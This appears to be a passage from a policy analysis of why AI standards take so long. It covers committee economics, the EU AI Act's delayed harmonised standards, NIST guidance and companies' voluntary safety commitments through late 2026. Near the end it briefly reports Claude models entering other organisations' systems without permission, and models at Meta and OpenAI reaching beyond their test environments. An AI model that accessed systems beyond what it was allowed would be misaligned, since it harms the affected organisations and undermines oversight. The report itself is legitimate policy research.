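A growing market slows a committee down only if the prize for winning grows faster than the cost of waiting. If winning is worth $240 million more than conceding, the expected delay doubles to 24 months, because each developer will now hold out even against a rival that is half as likely to concede. But if the monthly cost of delay also doubles, the expected delay goes back to 12 months.

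The formula assumes that both developers would rather have either standard than none. This is reasonable for plugs or Internet protocols, which are useful only if products work together, but it may be false for a safety standard. A developer that would prefer no standard loses nothing from delay and may even gain from it, so its c is zero or negative and it has no reason to concede.

The formula also works less well when the developers are unequal. In Bulow's version, each side's rate of conceding depends on how much its rival stands to win, which implies, implausibly, that the side with more to gain gives in sooner. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, note that one side can instead concede immediately because everyone expects the other to set the standard. They suggest that IBM may once have had this advantage in computing, and AT&T in American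 telephones.

In practice, a chair can overrule a lone objector, so holding out is less powerful than it is in the model, but it can still work. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2004 review of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. The review included a complaint that a single vocal person could obstruct a committee's progress.

### What happened when business came to the Internet

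The IETF gave economists a good opportunity to test whether commercial stakes slow committees down. Academics and government researchers dominated its early years, but private-sector organisations accounted for about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Companies brought their commercial disputes into its committees. Microsoft and AOL, for example, sent rival proposals to a committee on instant messaging while fighting over the same issue in the market.

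*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit from its standards. The 2010 draft covers 3,521 proposals. Simcoe measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a committee's email list that had .com or .net addresses in the year before the committee received a proposal.

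A committee might be slow because its subject is difficult, so Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with its other documents, which describe experiments or give advice. The other documents go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial conflict causes delay, a rise in company participation should slow standards more than it slows the other documents.

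Simcoe found that standards took 774 days on average and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. Simcoe's other methods gave estimates of 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or about four months to a year in total.

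The effect was largest for standards closest to users' applications, where companies were inventing new products fastest. The evidence on patents was less clear, because committees whose participants held more relevant patents did not have a significantly larger gap between standards and other documents.

The study is strong evidence that commercial conflict delays standards, although it uses the share of companies as a stand-in for conflict. It does not specifically support the war of attrition. In Simcoe's own model, companies can make concessions, and excessive delay is predicted only when their interests conflict and concessions are costly. If their interests do not conflict, a more valuable standard gives them a reason to agree sooner.

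The IETF also had the advantage of settling many of the Internet's basic protocols before companies had much money at stake. AI committees are writing their first standards when the affected developers already sell competing products.

### Other reasons for delay

Committee members sometimes disagree because nobody knows which proposal is better. Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) notes that when performance is hard to measure, people become more sceptical of a sponsor's claims about its proposal. AI evaluation has this problem, since experts still disagree about what its tests should measure. ISO/IEC do not count the time laboratories spend comparing test results towards their 36-month limit, so a standard that depends on new measurements may take longer than that.

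Standards bodies also rely on volunteers, whose employers generally cover their time and travel. A 2002 estimate put the annual cost to a medium or large company at $50,000 for each standards body it joined. Companies can leave the work to others and still benefit, and those that take part are often the ones with the most to gain from a particular result. This leaves fewer people to do the work and more conflict among them.

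Large companies can join many more standards bodies than anyone else. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 in 2003, while a university department or consumer group might manage one or two. Simcoe found that academic and non-profit authors waited three to six months longer for their standards, after allowing for routine delays. They may have had less to offer in exchange for support, whereas a company active on several committees can concede on one in return for help on another.

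Finally, the technology can change while the committee is writing. ISO and IEC do not allow technical changes once the final draft goes out for its vote, and officials can take up to 12 weeks to send it out. Anything researchers learn during the vote has to wait for the standard's next review. A committee that expects to finish after companies have adopted something else must cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document. In Simcoe's model, however, some waiting is useful because proposals improve from one round to the next, and a committee that settled too early would miss better ones.

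### What the delay can buy

Slow committees may choose better standards. In Farrell and Simcoe's version of the war of attrition, each firm knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. Both firms benefit from a better standard, but the firm whose proposal is chosen receives a larger share of the value. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and the better proposal wins.

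This selection takes longer when winning matters more. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's share and L is the loser's. If the winner's share rises from twice the loser's to three times, v doubles from 1 to 2, and a firm with a given proposal holds out twice as long. When v is high enough, the firms lose more from the delay than they gain from the better proposal, and they would do better to choose at random.

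This defence has a more serious problem when applied to AI safety. In the model, quality means value to the firms on the committee. A weak test that every AI system passes might be worth a great deal to developers and very little to the public, so a long contest between developers could select the wrong test.

It is also unclear whether slower agreement produces better standards. In earlier versions of the IETF study, Simcoe found that standards that took longer to agree on received more citations from other documents. This could be because the work was more careful, or because people argued most over the more important standards.

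Another defence of consensus is that people are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. ISO and IEC treat consensus as necessary for standards to be widely accepted and used. Consensus also matters in trade law, because a World Trade Organization agreement gives international standards a special status. The WTO's criteria for these standards include openness, impartiality and consensus, so standards made through a faster but more exclusive process could lose that status.

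Farrell and Saloner found that committees were slower than markets but more likely to end with everyone using the same standard, and did better overall. The case for committees is strongest for standards that make products work together. Once most companies use one type of plug, the rest have a good reason to follow. Developers have less reason to follow a safety standard, since they can gain by breaking it. Simcoe suggests that the lesson about conflict and delay also applies to codes of conduct, but warns that compliance may be the bigger problem there.

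### Can committees go faster?

Voting makes it harder for one company to block everyone else. The *Guidance on Decision-Making* of The Open Group, an industry consortium, gives each company one vote and requires 75% support. If twelve companies vote, it takes four to block a proposal. ISO/IEC already use a similar rule for their later votes, so more voting would mainly speed up the earlier stages. It would not eliminate delay. Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu (2023) analyse a game in which three players divide a prize by majority rule, but no possible majority can satisfy the demands of all its members, so someone still has to concede.

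A neutral member with a deciding vote may help more. Farrell and Simcoe show that this member does not need to know which proposal is better. The neutral member can wait while firms with weak proposals drop out, then choose at random if the deadlock continues. The more the firms have at stake, the sooner the neutral member should step in. For AI, government scientists or academics could fill this role, as long as the companies did not choose them.

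ISO/IEC also let committees publish an interim document while they continue to argue. A committee can issue experts' finished working draft as a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification, and it can also publish a Technical Specification when it cannot settle the technical issues in time for a full standard. The IETF's experience suggests that this could work, since documents that did not become standards took about six months less and did not slow down as more companies joined. But those documents were less important, so companies fought over them less. An interim specification could give developers an early common test, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the committee has resolved its disagreements.

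Reforms to the ordinary process can save time too. The IEC reported that its standards took 87 months on average in 1991. By 1999 it reported finishing a fifth of them in less than three years, in response to industry demands for faster work. These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the earlier delay was avoidable.

Companies in a hurry often set up a small group of their own. These groups can choose members who already agree, and some charge high fees that keep others out. But even a small group can deadlock, as the two developers in the example above did. Rivals can also form separate groups and leave their disagreement unresolved. The supporters of Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two rival video disc formats, each set up their own forum and then competed in the market. A closed group of AI developers might agree quickly on how to test models, but outsiders would have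 good reason to ask whether its members had chosen tests that suited them.

Committees can also start earlier, before companies have built products around competing designs. Farrell and Simcoe point out that companies have little reason to contribute that early, so universities and government laboratories must do more of the work. Publishing drafts early lets users and researchers find mistakes before the committee votes. The IETF puts its drafts in a public archive, where they expire after six months unless revised. But companies may start building products around an early draft, which gives them a new reason to resist changes to it.

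A committee that cannot agree on everything may still publish the parts it does agree on. Standards for Internet and computer products often leave some features for each company to decide. An AI committee could first agree on how developers should report test results and leave the pass mark for later. Outsiders could then compare models more easily, but a developer whose model did badly could still say it had followed the standard.

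## How long have AI standards taken so far?

The clearest record of how long AI standards take comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the company has to prove its compliance some other way. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

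### A request and two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the AI Act and gave them until April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

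The Act was still a proposal when the Commission made this request. Its final text appeared in July 2024, which left the committee nine months to match its drafts to the law. That September, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. In April, when the work was due, the standards bodies said they would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

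The European Commission then issued a replacement request. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) states that the request had to reflect the final law and that the work needed more time because the subjects were "technically complex and novel". But the new deadline was 31 August 2025, only 69 days after the decision. The standards bodies had already forecast that they would finish in 2026, so they were unlikely to meet it. A slide presentation in the records of the Council of the European Union puts the new deadline in August 2026, which would have fitted the forecast better, but the signed decision has the earlier date. At the end of August 2025, there was still no harmonised standard for the AI Act.

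### Emergency measures

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the public consultation on the requested standards was over and the committee had dealt with the comments.

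Two weeks later the boards changed the procedure. Normally a working group writes a draft, the public and the national bodies comment on it in an enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC would publish a draft without a formal vote if its enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

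Several key people involved opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and the working groups would still see each draft and could comment before the enquiry.

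That safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they hold over comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious mistake during the enquiry, companies could still rely on the flawed version until the committee replaced it. The benefit was that companies would have a standard to work from before their legal duties began. The decision also shows that the boards thought the ordinary consensus procedure would take too long, whatever had caused the earlier delays.

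### What the committee has finished

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and announced its publication at the end of that month. It became usable for legal purposes on 14 October, after the Commission reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The committee seems to have held a formal approval vote rather than skipping it, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that one closed on 11 June.

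EN 18286 sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise its work, including governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. It gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", but it covers the provider's internal procedures. An employer that buys recruitment software also needs to know how accurate the software is and whether it discriminates, and the standard cannot establish either.

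In late October 2026 the other requested standards were still in development. JTC 21 had produced many other documents. An information sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published and 35 in progress. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills professional AI ethicists should have. Some of this work may have taken experts away from the standards companies needed to comply with the law, which would explain why the boards paused new projects.

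EN 18286 took 38 months from the first request to adoption, and the Commission's review took another three. That is close to the normal pace for international standards, since ISO and IEC allow 36 months just to reach the approval stage. The Commission originally gave CEN and CENELEC about 23 months for all ten subjects.

### How missing standards postponed the law

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. With almost no standards available, the EU changed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

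The Commission first proposed to tie the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other support, according to a summary from the Austrian Parliament. It also proposed final dates after which the duties would apply in any case. This would have given companies on the committee an incentive to slow the standards, since they could have delayed their own obligations until those dates. In the war-of-attrition model, a company that gains from delay has no reason to concede.

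The final law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. It delays the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have started. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties mainly because standards and guidance were late and member states had not set up their national authorities on time, so standards bodies were only partly responsible.

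The delay will also have effects after 2027. A provider that lawfully puts a model of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling units of that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to bring stand-alone systems to market under this exemption.

Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that work on the standards is continuing despite the new dates. If JTC 21 finishes by the end of 2026 and the Commission again needs three months for its review, companies will have about eight months to apply the standards before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

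Some critics think the postponement did not fix the underlying problem. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those demands. People who want stronger protection have a different reason to object, because the public will wait longer for safeguards that legislators had already approved.

### Who sits on the committee

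JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Their employers are harder to establish because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who said what in meetings.

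Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products in private. Of the 143 committee members the campaign group identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that almost a quarter of these represented American companies.

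The Commission cites a different figure. A questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The campaign group identified fewer than half of the 300 experts, and people who answer a questionnaire about diversity may differ from those who ignore it. The campaigners may also have counted as industry some consultants who called themselves independent in the questionnaire. Nobody outside the committee can check, because the affiliations are secret.

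Numbers alone do not show who has influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these grants have to cover all their work on standards. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 and explain the law to the experts, but they do not write the standards.

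Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 because it wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and the publication of documents. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules would shut out every company that provides AI systems, and that the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good argument against copying all of the rules, but it does not explain why members' employers should be secret, since a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and still disclose who employs them.

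In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president about the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership. In the letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In her final decision on 25 November, set out in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

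### A finished international standard that Europe could not use

Adopting an existing standard could have saved time. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in December 2023, only seven months after the Commission's first request. It covers much the same ground as EN 18286. Their joint committee on AI first met in April 2018, so the standard took at most five years and eight months.

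The Commission decided that the ISO management standard was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it defines risk differently and has a different overall aim. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage the first kind of risk well, for example by insuring itself against lawsuits over a biased recruitment tool, and still do little for the applicants the tool rejects.

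A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Companies that obtained one early may be able to reuse some of the paperwork for EN 18286, but they still have to meet the European requirements.

### Faster work in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has produced AI guidance much more quickly. In January 2021 Congress gave it two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In October 2023 President Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce a companion document on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and NIST published it on schedule in July 2024.

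NIST consulted widely on both documents but wrote them itself, so no group of companies had to agree on the final text. The stakes were also lower than in Europe, because the guidance is voluntary and following it brings no legal presumption of compliance. Lower stakes similarly helped the IETF finish its less important documents faster than its standards.

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up consensus standards. Its staff gather suggestions from the public, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and submit it to a standards body for its usual process. The first subjects included documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. This could shorten the early stage, when a committee's experts write their working draft. Companies may also accept a draft from a public agency more readily than one from a competitor. But they can still object later,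 so the project will save the most time on subjects where the main obstacle is the lack of a starting text.

The Frontier Model Forum avoids broad consensus by keeping its membership small. Four of its six members founded it in July 2023, and the other two, Amazon and Meta, joined in May 2024. The Forum has published reports on how developers can test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they can use. In March 2025, 20 months after it began, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

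The Forum's reports can later feed into formal standards. But outsiders have no vote on its recommendations, and members face no penalty for ignoring them, so the Forum's speed is weak evidence that the same companies could quickly agree on a binding rule.

### The record so far

| Document | Work began | Promised | Delivered | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU standard on quality management, EN 18286 | May 2023 | April 2025, then August 2025 | Adopted July 2026, legal effect October 2026 | 41 |
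| EU standards on the other nine subjects | May 2023 | April 2025, then August 2025, then end of 2026 | Still in development in late October 2026 | More than 40 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | April 2018 at the earliest | No public date | December 2023 | At most 68 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | January 2023 | 25 |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | October 2023 | July 2024 | July 2024 | 9 |
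| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | July 2023 | No public date | March 2025 | 20 |

AI developers released several generations of models during these periods. Between the first meeting of the ISO/IEC committee and the publication of ISO/IEC 42001, OpenAI released its first GPT model and every generation up to GPT-4. Between the Commission's request in May 2023 and the second missed deadline in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4, Google replaced PaLM 2 with two generations of Gemini, and OpenAI released GPT-5. All three companies had released newer models by the time EN 18286 took legal effect. These counts are rough because companies choose their own version numbers and some new versions change more than others.

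The rules in EN 18286 on record-keeping and responsibility apply whichever model a company uses, so a new generation of models does not make them obsolete. Standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are more likely to become outdated, because a buyer may learn little about later models from a test that challenged those of 2023. Europe is still waiting for those standards. Guidance issued quickly can also soon be out of date. NIST published its framework two months after the release of ChatGPT and needed a separate document on generative AI a year and a half later.

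### How much of the delay came from industry?

Much of Europe's delay came from the way governments planned the work. The Commission made its first request about 14 months before the final law appeared, so the committee spent more than half of its original 23 months working from a legal text that could still change. If those 23 months had started in July 2024, when the law was final, the deadline would have fallen in June 2026, only a month before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. This is generous to the standards bodies, because the committee had existed since 2021. The other nine subjects would have been late even on this timetable.

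The Commission also asked for a lot. It wanted standards on all ten subjects by the same date, with objectively verifiable criteria and, where relevant, methods of testing. The standards had to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, fit with existing standards for products such as machinery, and reflect the state of the art. Experts can more easily measure whether a machine guard stops a hand than whether recruitment software respects a person's dignity. But the Commission had a good reason to be demanding, since a harmonised standard brings legal protection and a vague one would let companies claim that protection without doing much to earn it.

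When the standards were late, the Commission had the option under the AI Act of writing its own technical rules, known as common specifications. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it was not planning to do so and might issue guidance instead. Common specifications would have taken time too, and the Commission valued the committee members' technical knowledge. But without common specifications, companies still depended on a process that had already missed two deadlines.

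It is much harder to say how much delay came from disagreement between companies. Simcoe could study the IETF because its drafts and email lists were public. JTC 21 keeps its minutes and working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot see which objections delayed a draft, who raised them or how long they lasted. Companies may have fought over requirements that would favour one of them, or experts may have been unsure how to measure robustness. The public record fits both explanations, and it neither supports nor rules out the claim that industry deliberately stalled the standards.

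By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It refers developers to a code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, developers could first rely on it in about June 2030.

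## Have AI companies kept their public promises?

AI companies have kept some of their public promises, but outsiders often cannot tell which. The fullest evidence concerns eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, mostly in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on public evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

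### Eight promises and 30 questions

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

The commitments fill only three pages, with no explanation of what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore used the commitments' own wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

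| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect the public from them | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
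| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir counts |

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. The paper calls 76% substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random to 53% of the indicators would agree about half the time. Vague wording in the companies' promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying how.

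The total score also depends on how many indicators each commitment has, and public reporting has seven while rewards for outsiders have only two. Giving all eight commitments equal weight lowers the average to 49%, but OpenAI still comes first and Apple last. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the other companies had at least 15.

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
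|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% each |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% |
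| Adobe, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. The higher scores in this table come from the paper's list of individual indicators and are the ones that match the 53% average.

### Following one promise through the scoring

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to protect proprietary and unreleased weights, and Wang and colleagues used three indicators to assess whether they had. They counted only evidence about the weights or the AI systems themselves, so a company got no credit for good general cybersecurity.

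| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | 1: describes secure research environments that protect weights | 1: describes controls that require two people to act together | 0: publishes nothing specific to weights |
| Runs a programme to detect threats from insiders | 0: no evidence | 1: its safety framework mentions one | 0: sells such a service, but does not clearly use it for its own AI |
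| Limits access to staff who need it | 1: describes an internal system that controls access to weights | 0: describes access controls, but not for weights specifically | 0: no evidence |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 0% |

Microsoft also scored 67%, and Amazon and Google scored 33%. Every other company scored zero except Palantir, whose score depends on the method. The researchers did not consider Palantir a frontier developer, so the promise hardly applied to it. The average is 23% if Palantir gets full marks by default, 17% if it gets zero, and 18% if it is left out.

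### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Salesforce got a zero for internal red-teaming despite reporting 19 exercises, because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Anthropic may well limit access to its model weights but not have described the limits in the terms the researchers wanted.

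Companies can have good reasons for saying little about security, since details might help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably publish basic facts without much danger. A zero also matters less for Meta, which lets anyone download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model the researchers scored. After the release, Meta had no secret weights for that model left to protect.

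A zero for public reporting is more serious because the companies promised to publish this information. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Nvidia published some results but did not earn the point because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Every company earned the point for describing what its model could do, which also helps advertise the model.

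Points can be misleading too. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for marking AI-generated content. Without these points, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that did not apply to it.

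The researchers' choice of models also raises doubts. They scored each company on what they considered its flagship model at the end of 2024. They used Gemini 1.0 for Google, which had already released newer versions, and Phi-4, a small model, for Microsoft. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so Microsoft could argue that its promise didn't cover Phi-4. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

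An earlier check by a different method gave similar results. A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked each what it had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and reports from outsiders.

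### Did signing change what companies did?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other companies scored 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two gaps largely reflect the same companies' scores, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so early signing by itself does not explain the higher scores.

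Forum membership itself earned companies some points, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two indicators on information sharing. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only slightly, from 34 percentage points to about 30.

A more likely explanation is that the White House wrote the commitments with frontier developers in mind, and the Forum admits only frontier developers. These companies already had reasons to test their models and publish reports on them. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such testing. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the early signatories' existing business practices fit the commitments better.

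To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox could make such a comparison for chemical companies, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their results can't show how much the promises changed, if they changed anything.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

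The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Wang and colleagues list 16 original signatories, and four more companies joined later.

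At least seven of the 16 companies had published a framework by the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain those three. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline or as the Paris summit began. This timing suggests that a public promise with a deadline can get companies to act, although legislators were also considering requiring such frameworks.

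xAI's document was a draft. The company said that it would revise the draft within three months, but took about six. Its record shows how much depends on what counts as keeping the promise, since xAI was on time if a draft is enough and late if it is not.

The seven are mostly large American companies and may not be typical of the other signatories, which included Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. Another signatory, G42, also has a framework. Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to verify. Outsiders can see whether a company has published one, but they would need its test results to know whether it had stopped work on a model that crossed a threshold.

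### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the same document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to systems more intelligent than people.

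The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
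- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess independently whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies made the promise about hacking in response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

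Microsoft and Amazon, the most notable companies not to sign the Accord, both scored higher on the 2023 commitments than Nvidia, which did sign. No foreign company signed the Accord, whereas companies from Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Seoul commitments.

Microsoft signed Britain's Dumfries House Principles, which took two months to negotiate after a meeting called by King Charles. They call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

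The Accord carries no penalties, but according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Duball reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the Accord was "a start". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The December deadlines

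The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. The list of companies now includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
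|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| Internal team | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
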